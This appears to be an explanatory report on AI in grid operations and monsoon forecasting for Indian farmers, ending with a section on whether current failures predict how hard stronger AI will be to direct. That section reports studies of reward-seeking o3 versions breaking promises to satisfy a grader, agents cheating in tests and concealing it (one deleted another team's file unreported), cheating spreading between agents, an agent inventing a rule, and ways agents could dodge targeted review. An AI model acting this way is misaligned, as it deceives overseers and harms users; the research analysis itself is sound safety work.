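A mistake in a control room can affect people who had no part in the decision, and one failure on a grid can cause others. Wrongly rejecting a maintenance request usually causes a delay, but wrongly approving one could contribute to a blackout. A second check is therefore worth paying for even if the AI is right most of the time. People, like Alibaba's packers, may also have information that the system lacks. For example, an engineer may have just heard by phone that a repair is running late.

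Responsibility is another reason. An article by Slate on AI for electric utilities argues that utilities need to settle who is responsible as AI takes a larger part in decisions, and urges caution about using generative AI for critical decisions in near real time. If a reviewer approves each outage, it is clear who is responsible, but holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to disagree.

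Outage planning usually allows time for human review. Some requests arrive 90 to 120 days ahead, so a few minutes of review make little difference. There is no time for review when a cluster must cut its power within 40 seconds or a computing job needs a machine immediately, so people approve the rules and limits beforehand. This is safer when mistakes are minor and reversible, such as pausing the wrong training run, which wastes some computing time. Switching off the wrong power line could leave a town without electricity.

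Control room operators are also cautious about systems that change after approval. The conference panel advised against continuously retraining a model on live grid data, because operators need to be able to test a version and reproduce its results. Operators can still use reviewers' corrections to improve the next version.

A person in charge won't necessarily correct the AI's mistakes. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation catches none of them, and one who often overrules good advice makes the system worse. To tell whether human approval works, utilities would have to record how often reviewers reject the AI's advice and how often the reviewers turn out to be right. Neither Khuhro nor CAISO's officials give these figures for the California system. The figures would matter more if the AI began to produce recommendations faster than people could check them.

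## Field experiments and surveys in farming and water management

Farmers usually get a forecast as a text message or a phone call, and then decide what to do. An accurate forecast won't help farmers who miss the message, don't believe it or can't afford to act on it. India has run the largest programme to send farmers AI forecasts, but the best experimental evidence comes from an earlier forecast that did not use the new AI weather models.

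### India's 2025 text messages

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area, according to a minister's written reply to parliament reported in New Kerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms*. The forecasts combined two AI models with historical rainfall records and went out weekly in five languages. The state of Odisha also made recorded voice calls to nearly a million farmers.

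The nonprofit Precision Development (PxD) led the design of the messages and tested several rounds of wording with farmers (PxD, 2025). In focus groups, farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, even when it met the technical definition. Aitken and colleagues therefore changed what the forecast predicted, counting only rains that came after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south.

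Each forecast covered a grid cell about 220 km from north to south, so farmers far apart received the same probabilities even if their rains began on different dates. In five cells, the ministry sent a forecast one to three days after the lasting rains had begun. It kept sending forecasts until the weather service had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of a cell, and that declaration doesn't depend only on local rain.

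The economist Michael Kremer said the programme was "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested", according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. He made this projection before the researchers had surveyed farmers about their harvests. Kremer co-founded PxD and co-directs the initiative that produced the forecasts. Such a ratio is possible because text messages cost so little. If it cost ten cents to reach each farmer, an average gain of $10 would be enough, but the actual gain still has to be measured.

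### What farmers said on the phone

The government reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar adjusted their planting decisions, mainly sowing times and land preparation, though some changed crops, seed or other inputs (Asia Insurance Post, *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented*, 2025).

PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that researchers randomly selected 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh from areas where the ministry had sent the texts, and that government call centres phoned them for the survey. All of these farmers were registered with a scheme that supports landholders, so the survey provides little evidence about people who farm land they don't own. The figures count the farmers selected, not those who answered, and farmers who had found the messages useful may have been more willing to talk about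 them.

A larger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. The monsoon stalled for weeks in 2025, which gave every farmer a reason to change plans. Suppose 40% of farmers who received the texts changed their sowing date, but 35% of similar farmers without the texts did too. The forecast would then have changed the decisions of only about 5% of farmers. People may also tell a government caller what they think the government wants to hear. Multiplying 38.8 million by 31–52% therefore would not give a reliable estimate of how many farmers the forecasts influenced.

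Farmers' praise for a forecast doesn't show that it was accurate. In a 2024 pilot described in PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, 90% of farmers surveyed by phone found the information useful for planting decisions. About nine in ten of the pilot's farmers had received the weather service's forecast of total seasonal rain. The economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry had earlier found this kind of forecast to be remarkably inaccurate.

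A randomised trial in Odisha should provide better evidence about the 2025 forecasts. The state randomly chose 57 administrative areas, called blocks, to receive the voice calls. Farmers in the comparison blocks still got the ministry's texts (Harigaya, 2025, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*). The trial therefore tests what the calls add to the texts, not what the forecasts achieve by themselves. If the two groups behave alike, the forecasts may have been useless, or the texts may have been enough.

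The researchers registered the trial in October 2025, after the first round of surveys had begun in August, so registration offers less protection than usual against choosing outcomes to fit the results. The first round reached 2,058 farmers. According to an update in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the researchers planned a second round of questions about yields, sales and spending, and moved the end date to June 30, 2026. The registry entries contain no results.

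### Why send probabilities

The ministry did not text farmers instructions such as "sow now" or "wait". Aitken and colleagues argue that sending everyone instructions is a mistake when a forecaster can't see each farmer's circumstances, such as savings, irrigation, seed and other income. Their argument is close to Hayek's point about local knowledge.

Take their example of a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start, and suppose that sowing now instead of waiting gains a farmer $100 if the rains last. If they don't, a farmer whose family has a secure outside income loses $150 in seed and labour. A farmer with no other income loses the same $150 but also has to borrow at high interest to feed the family, so the total harm is equivalent to losing $400. These amounts are illustrative:

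| | Secure farmer | Cautious farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the rains last | $100 | $100 |
| Harm if they don't | $150 | $400 |
| Average result of sowing at 30% risk | +$25 | −$50 |
| Highest risk worth taking | 40% | 20% |

With a gain of G and a harm of H, sowing is worthwhile as long as the risk is below

G / (G + H).

This is the newsvendor rule in another form. At a 30% risk, the secure farmer should sow and the cautious one should wait, so any single instruction is wrong for one of them. At 10% both should sow, and at 50% both should wait, so a single instruction would do no harm. Giving farmers the probability matters when it falls between their different limits, as it often will among millions of farmers.

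Aitken and colleagues prove that, on average, no farmer does worse with well-calibrated probabilities than with a simpler message derived from them. They assume that farmers understand the probabilities, though they accept that understanding varies with the wording. Someone who reads "30%" as "it probably won't happen" might do better with plain advice. Aitken and colleagues also assume that one farmer's choice doesn't affect another's income, which is reasonable for one village but less so for 38.8 million farmers. If a forecast of early rain persuaded many of them to plant cotton, the price of cotton could fall.

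Advice tailored to the farmer can also work. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomised the rollout of a phone advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha. The service increased production and reduced crop losses, especially in areas with too much or too little rain, according to PxD's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025). PxD built the service, so it has an interest in this result. The case for giving farmers probabilities instead of instructions is weaker when the advice takes their situation into account than when a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives everyone the same instructions.

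### Decisions as a test of a forecast

Aitken and colleagues also argue that changed decisions can be a better test of a forecast than yields or profits. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and precautions cost $10 and save $50 if it comes. Taking them gains a farmer 0.8 × $50 − $10 = $30 on average. But if the flood doesn't come during an experiment, farmers who acted on the forecast will end up $10 worse off than farmers who didn't receive it. Adding more farmers won't correct this, because they all had the same weather. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment over many years and regions.

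Yields can also be a poor measure of benefit when farmers care more about avoiding disaster than raising their average income. A farmer who expects a dry spell may buy drought-tolerant seed and be better off because the risk is lower, even though the seed yields less in a normal year.

Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring whether farmers change their decisions. If the forecast is calibrated and accounts for what farmers already know, and they understand it, anyone who changes a decision because of it can expect to gain. The number of people who change is therefore a minimum for the number who benefit. A confident but wrong forecast also changes decisions, so this test works only if researchers have checked the forecast's accuracy separately. It also requires a comparison group, which the phone surveys in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh lacked.

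### The Telangana trial

Burlig, Jina and colleagues ran such an experiment in the state of Telangana in 2022, reported in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025). They sampled about five farmers from each of 250 villages. They randomly chose 100 villages to be offered a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to be offered neither. The forecast came from Germany's Potsdam Institute about 40 days before the rains and used climate data from the preceding months to find "tipping points" that lead to the monsoon. The trial therefore tested whether a good forecast helps farmers, but it did not test whether AI helps them.

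Before giving out the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when the rains might come. Some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. The forecast correctly predicted an average year. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, since a later monsoon usually means a worse harvest, and good news for those who had expected late rain.

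The forecast brought farmers' expectations 26% closer to the actual date. The insurance offer had almost no effect on expectations, so a visit from researchers can't explain the change. Farmers in the forecast villages then changed their plans in the directions that the researchers had predicted. The table combines their results with figures from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, and compares farmers with others who had similar expectations but got no forecast:

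| What the farmer had expected | News in the forecast | Land cultivated | Overall farm investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | Bad | −22% | −0.08 standard deviations, possibly chance |
| Average monsoon | As expected | No change | No change |
| Late monsoon | Good | +21% | +0.31 standard deviations |

Farmers who got good news were also 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. A difference in investment as large as the one between the good-news and bad-news groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials, which is strong evidence that farmers act on a forecast they trust.

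The evidence that they ended up better off is weaker. Food spending per person rose by 7%, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. If the forecast had no effect, an increase as large as either of these would occur by chance about one time in 20. Other spending did not change.

Profits are harder to interpret, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. When Burlig and colleagues left out the farmers affected by flooding, profits rose by about $493 for those with good news and fell by about $341 for those with bad news, according to J-PAL, though both estimates are imprecise. The fall is puzzling because the forecast was right and the farmers with bad news had adjusted to it. Their extra income from other businesses was only about $80, which could also be due to chance. They may have accepted lower profits in return for less risk, which would fit Aitken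 and colleagues' argument. They may also have cut back too far.

The trial covered only one season, and the forecast was correct that season. The researchers told farmers it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, so farmers who trust it will plan for the wrong date in roughly one year in four. The trial can't show how much that would cost them. The delivery was also unusually good. Researchers partnered with a respected crop institute, visited the farmers in person, and gave them more notice than the 2025 texts did. Only about 30% of the villages' farmland was irrigated, and farmers who can pump water when the rains are late have less reason to respond to a forecast.

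### The weather service's system in 2026

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched its own AI forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that the forecasts combine AI with conventional weather models and give probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. They cover 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one Union Territory, mostly in areas that depend on rain. In Telangana, farmers can get them on WhatsApp as text, voice notes or images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. The Telangana programme has a research partner to evaluate it, but Evidence Action gives no results.

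The minister who launched the system gave its margin of error as about four days. Whether that is good depends on how far ahead the forecast is made, since NeuralGCM's average error in 2025 was about twice as large for lead times beyond 15 days as for shorter ones. An average error of four days would be impressive for a forecast made four weeks ahead but poor for one made a week ahead. The minister's figure may also not be an average error.

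The 2026 season was a hard test because El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, was developing. Sharma (2026) reports in *June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall* that India received 99.5 mm of rain in June, 40% below the normal 165.3 mm. The agriculture minister put the shortfall at 33%, according to Prokerala's *El Nino* (2026). On June 17, rainfall in central India was 62% below normal and the monsoon was late in Maharashtra, according to the government research institute ICAR-CRIDA (2026). By July 8, farmers had sown about 9 million hectares less than a year earlier, and the late rains had particularly affected soybean and cotton.

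A forecast is most valuable in such a year, because farmers who rely on the usual dates will be wrong. If the system gave Maharashtra's blocks a low chance of rain by mid-June, it could have saved many farmers from sowing too early. But these accounts of the season don't report how accurate the block forecasts were. The dry June alone doesn't show this, since a system that predicted late rains would have been right. To check the forecasts' accuracy, outsiders would need a public archive of each Wednesday's probabilities, like the one for 2025, and the date the rains began in each block.

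IMD's best-known forecast that year, for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, was wrong. On May 15, IMD predicted that the monsoon would arrive on May 26, but it came on June 4. The nine-day error was well outside the forecast's four-day margin, and The Asian Age's *Monsoon* (2026) calls it only the second miss in 21 years. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, argue that if a forecast can be nine days out for a whole state, it can be even further out for a single field. That is a fair warning to farmers who plan by the Kerala date, but it is weak evidence about IMD's block forecasts, which are separate and which IMD updates every week. The Kerala date also correlates only weakly with when the rains begin in the rest of India.

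### Floods, reservoirs and fisheries

Flood forecasts can also trigger aid before the water arrives. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh when forecasts showed severe flooding on the Jamuna River. Researchers found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that had not been paid. A false alarm would not have wasted all the money, because poor families could still have used it. As in Telangana, the forecasts were conventional. Charities have piloted early payments based on Google's AI flood forecasts in Nigeria and elsewhere. A pilot can show whether the money arrives in time, but measuring how much early payment helps requires a comparison group.

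The evidence on reservoirs has the same gap. At Lake Mendocino in California, operators used to release water in winter to leave room for floods, even when no storm was coming. In 2020, they used forecasts to decide when it was safe to keep more, and stored about 19% more water than the old rules would have allowed. The forecasts were again conventional, and people made the decisions. If AI forecasts were more accurate further ahead, operators might be able to keep more water, but the forecasts would have to be reliable in the rare storms that threaten the dam.

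The fishery experiments with language models described earlier used simulated boats, and the software automatically reported every agent's catch truthfully. Real quotas depend on uncertain counts of fish and on crews who may hide part of their catch, so field trials would have to test the inspections as well as the AI.

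## Whether these limits show how hard more capable AI would be to direct

The weaknesses of current AI systems suggest an argument about future ones:

1. AI systems fall short when they manage complex things such as power grids, farms and businesses.
2. They fall short because those things are complex.
3. People will give more capable AI systems more complex work.
4. More capable systems will therefore be hard to direct.

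These limits don't establish that more capable AI would be hard to direct, though it may be. Current systems do well at some very complex tasks and badly at some simple ones, and a system that does its job badly isn't necessarily hard to direct. Wrong goals, cheating and failed checks are better evidence about how hard AI is to direct.

### Testing the argument

AI ensembles predict record heat better than a leading physics-based model, even though the global atmosphere is as complex as anything AI now forecasts or manages. Yet GPT 6.1 Sol failed at the much simpler task of renting out a single lantern, which it promised to two customers. One likely reason for the difference is that weather models train on decades of recorded outcomes, while an agent in a new shop has only its own few months of experience.

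Complexity explains some failures. A neural network that gets 98% of a grid's on/off choices right can still produce an infeasible schedule, because the choices interact. But other failures come from missing tools, stale records and bad instructions, which people can fix without simplifying the grid or the shop.

People will probably give more capable systems harder work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that competition pushes firms to use AI agents wherever they are cheap, even when nobody can afford to check the results. The systems can also do increasingly long jobs. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by April 2026 models could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three hours. Most forecasters had not expected this until the end of the year. Still, people decide which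 work to hand over. California's grid operator, for example, has kept the final decision on outages with its reviewers.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from a system's poor performance that it is hard to direct. A weather model that misses a heatwave pursues no goal of its own, and everyone can see the error within days. An agent that makes record profits while ignoring refund requests is better at its job but harder to direct. Performance and ease of direction can vary separately, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

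### Whether longer tasks make errors more random

A system that fails at random needs different supervision from one that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer. They gave models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

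Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a shop should order 100 units. A manager who orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so the error-incoherence is 100%. A manager who always orders 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so the error-incoherence is 0%. Averaging several attempts would correct the first manager's error but not the second's.

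Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance between attempts. Even on the same question, attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others but less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

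Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute this interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions instead of the models. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence, because it rates a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent. In the discussion of that post, members of the research team accepted that they had overstated some implications for AI safety and had measured only whether errors are consistent between attempts, but they defended the link with task length as "extremely robust".

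The link between length and incoherence is probably real, and it fits the business simulations, where GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in two others. But it is weak evidence of how hard the systems are to direct. Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls, and a nearly perfect agent could still score 99%. The tasks were also far shorter than running a shop for 200 days, and the models tested are now old.

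Random errors are also often easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent could similarly draft several schedules and compare them before acting. It can't do this after placing an order or switching off a power line, so checking beforehand matters more for actions that nobody can undo.

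### Failures that progress removes

On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, nearly all these limits are competence failures that will disappear as AI improves. Recent progress strongly supports this view. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), the public and AI experts had all underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

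Forecasting shows how quickly a limit can disappear. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on the platform Metaculus. The AI team was behind by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

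But some forecasts of fast progress were right or even too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd adds that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. These results show that AI does not always beat forecasts, but they make it unwise to assume that a weakness found in 2025 or 2026 will last.

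This view is probably right about competence. A stronger agent will make fewer double bookings, and a better forecaster will be less overconfident. But these forecasts concern test scores, task lengths and revenue, which don't measure whether people can get a system to do what they want.

### Goals that nobody can state fully

A more pessimistic view is that poor performance today hides faults in the goals people set, and that more capable systems will expose them. Hägele and colleagues raise this concern themselves. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training goal and how far that goal departs from what people intended. Greater ability can reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it doesn't correct the goal, so they worry that the fault in the goal would then account for most of the remaining error.

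A larger share of the error doesn't have to mean more harm, because the total error may have fallen. Whether ability makes a wrong goal more harmful depends on the mistake. In the earlier example of a utility that commits power a day ahead, suppose again that a manager enters $600 as the shortage price instead of $150. A perfect solver then buys too much power, but it still loses less than a crude planner that ignores the price and commits the best guess of demand, which loses an average of $750 an hour. But if the manager enters $40, the solver follows that wrong price exactly, so it commits only 90 MW and loses $1,387.50, nearly twice as much as the crude planner.

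A person who notices a mistyped price can correct it, but a system that has learned to satisfy whatever scores its work is harder to correct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They point out that normal behaviour can't reveal it. If the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the grader acts exactly like one that serves the developers.

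To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

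| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preference affected the late version far more. On average, the models also increasingly sided with the grader in 14 programming tests, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. These were research versions of an old model without safety training, so the rates don't describe the models in use today. But more training made the problem worse, at least in this run, and that matters for directing stronger systems. An agent trained to keep a utility's reported costs low could look well directed for years, until it found a way to lower them by causing a cost the report leaves out, such as wear on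 a turbine.

### Cheating rates

If greater ability always made such behaviour worse, the strongest models would cheat most. They don't. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. In one, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting this. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site and Faisal's article:

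| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated least. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 earned similar amounts in the vending-machine simulation, but Grok cheated about 12 times as often here. The estimates are rough (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the gaps between the highest and lowest rates are too large to be due to chance.

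The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between cheating and ability either. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly affect how often a model cheats. Developers can therefore reduce cheating without making models weaker, which is evidence against the view that more capable systems must be harder to direct.

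The low rates are less reassuring than they look because they count only the cheating that a test can detect. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning, did not reliably admit to it when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A model that acts to please its grader would also behave well in any cheating test it recognised. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating could become a larger threat to testing if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat. The rate could then stay the same while each case did more harm and became harder to catch.

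### Checking 700 decisions a day

Even if developers could train models to cheat less, people would still need to find the remaining errors. Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking will become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI takes over. The argument is theoretical, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible.

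Suppose an AI system makes 700 decisions a day, roughly the number of outage requests in California, and gets 1% of them, or seven, wrong. If reviewers check a random 10% of the decisions and recognise every error they see, they will find an average of 0.7 errors a day, and none on about 48% of days. After 30 days, they will have checked 2,100 decisions and found about 21 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, but about 189 other errors will have got through.

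Reviewers can do better by choosing what to check. Suppose 70 of the requests are unusual, perhaps because they involve old equipment, and those contain four of the seven errors. A program might also be able to test every decision against the grid's limits, and suppose five of the seven errors break one. With 70 human checks a day, the results are:

| Method | Errors found per day | Errors that mostly get through |
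|---|---|---|
| 70 random decisions | 0.7 | All kinds equally |
| The 70 unusual decisions | 4.0 | All errors in ordinary-looking decisions |
| 50 unusual decisions and 20 random others | 3.0 | Errors in ordinary-looking decisions |
| Automatic test of all 700, then 70 random others | 5.2 | Errors that break no stated limit |

Checking only the unusual requests finds the most errors for the time spent, but the reviewer learns nothing about the other 630 requests. An agent that knew the policy could also hide a bad decision by making it look ordinary. Using 20 of the checks on random ordinary requests finds one fewer error a day, but it lets the reviewer estimate how many errors the targeted checks miss.

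The automatic test does best, and it takes almost no human time. It can't find errors that break none of the program's limits, such as a plan based on a wrong price or an outdated record, or one that overloads a line whose limit someone left out. In the rental shop, the test would have caught the double-booked lantern but not Claude Opus 5.5's low prices.

Suppose the AI improves and never breaks a stated limit. It makes two errors a day instead of seven, but these are the two that the automatic test couldn't find. With 70 random checks a day, about 1.8 errors still get through, so the people relying on the system are no safer than before. Growth in the number of decisions can also cancel an improvement. If the error rate falls to 0.1% but the system makes 7,000 decisions a day, it still makes seven errors, and 70 random checks a day find only about one every two weeks.

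### Using AI to check AI

AI could do the checking, but adding a second checker helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. If one checker misses 10% of errors and a second, independent one misses 10% of those, only 1% get through, compared with 10% if both miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots can create false confidence.

Errors can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat that agents saw, 34% of them cheated. In the example of 700 decisions, the seven errors a day might therefore be an average of nine days with none and one day with 70. A random check of 70 decisions on that day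 would almost certainly find some of the errors, but about 63 would already have got through.

Researchers are also studying how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, including asking models to debate each other in front of the judge or to criticise their own work. These methods help in some conditions. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises earlier research in which supervision failed when the gap in ability was too large, and Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found that it succeeded less often against stronger systems. Much of this research uses games and other artificial tasks, so it can't show when supervision would fail in a control room. It is still evidence against the idea that reviewers could supervise much stronger systems with their present methods.

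Deliberately planting errors is a useful technique. Efroni puts detectable opportunities to cheat into ordinary programming tasks, so that a program can count how often agents take them. A utility could likewise add a few requests with known faults to each day's queue and record how many its reviewers, human or AI, catch. This would measure how well the reviewers perform, which none of the methods in the table does.

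### Domains that are easy to measure

Resource management is easier to supervise than most of the work people might give to advanced AI. Forecasts can be checked against the next day's weather, meters record demand, and software can quickly work out whether a schedule would overload a line. Catalini and colleagues place work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check in a "Safe Industrial Zone", and work that is cheap to automate but costs too much to check in a "Runaway Risk Zone". They assume that human time limits checking, which is too pessimistic for physical limits because software already checks those. AISI similarly considers cheating most dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research, or where mistakes have severe consequences, as in military decisions.

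People who can direct AI well on a power grid, where results are easy to measure, may still fail in a field where nobody can tell good work from bad. Failure on a grid would be more worrying, because mistakes are easier to detect there. The lack of published figures on how many errors California's reviewers catch is therefore a modest reason for concern. It doesn't show that the reviewers do badly, but it suggests that an organisation may put an AI system into daily use without publishing evidence that its checks work, even where it could easily collect that evidence.

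Some aspects of these systems are hard to measure, though. A solver can prove that a schedule is nearly optimal for the prices it was given, but it can't prove that those prices reflect the harm a blackout would do to a hospital. Burlig and colleagues needed a randomised trial in 250 villages to test whether a correct forecast left farmers better off, and the answer was still uncertain.

### Which failures are informative

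To tell whether a failure says much about directing stronger AI, it helps to ask whether it would have happened if the system had done its assigned task perfectly:

| Failure | Would it remain? | Evidence about directing stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| A missed heatwave, an infeasible schedule, a double-booked lantern | No | Weak |
| A wrong price or a missing line limit | Yes | Strong, because the fault is in what people specified |
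| Cartels and ignored refunds by agents told only to make money | Probably | Moderate, because some models refused to collude |
| Reviewers who can't recognise a bad decision in time | Yes | Strong, because better AI doesn't give them more time or knowledge |

A few competence failures are more informative than the table suggests. DeepSeek received a cleaning rule every morning, but it invented a contradictory rule and then broke the original. A more capable agent would probably make this mistake less often. But people direct agents mainly through instructions, so an agent that can replace a clear instruction with a rule it made up is a problem for control as well as performance.

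Incompetence can also hide more serious failures. An agent that can barely keep a shop open has little chance to exploit a badly written goal, so its good behavior is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. In the o3 experiment, a developer who tested only the early version would have found a 16-point difference between pleasing the grader and keeping a promise, with little sign of the 78-point difference that appeared later. A direct test for resource management would give several generations of models the same flawed goal, such as lowering the costs in a report that omits wear on machines, and measure whether the stronger models exploit the omission more or point it out.
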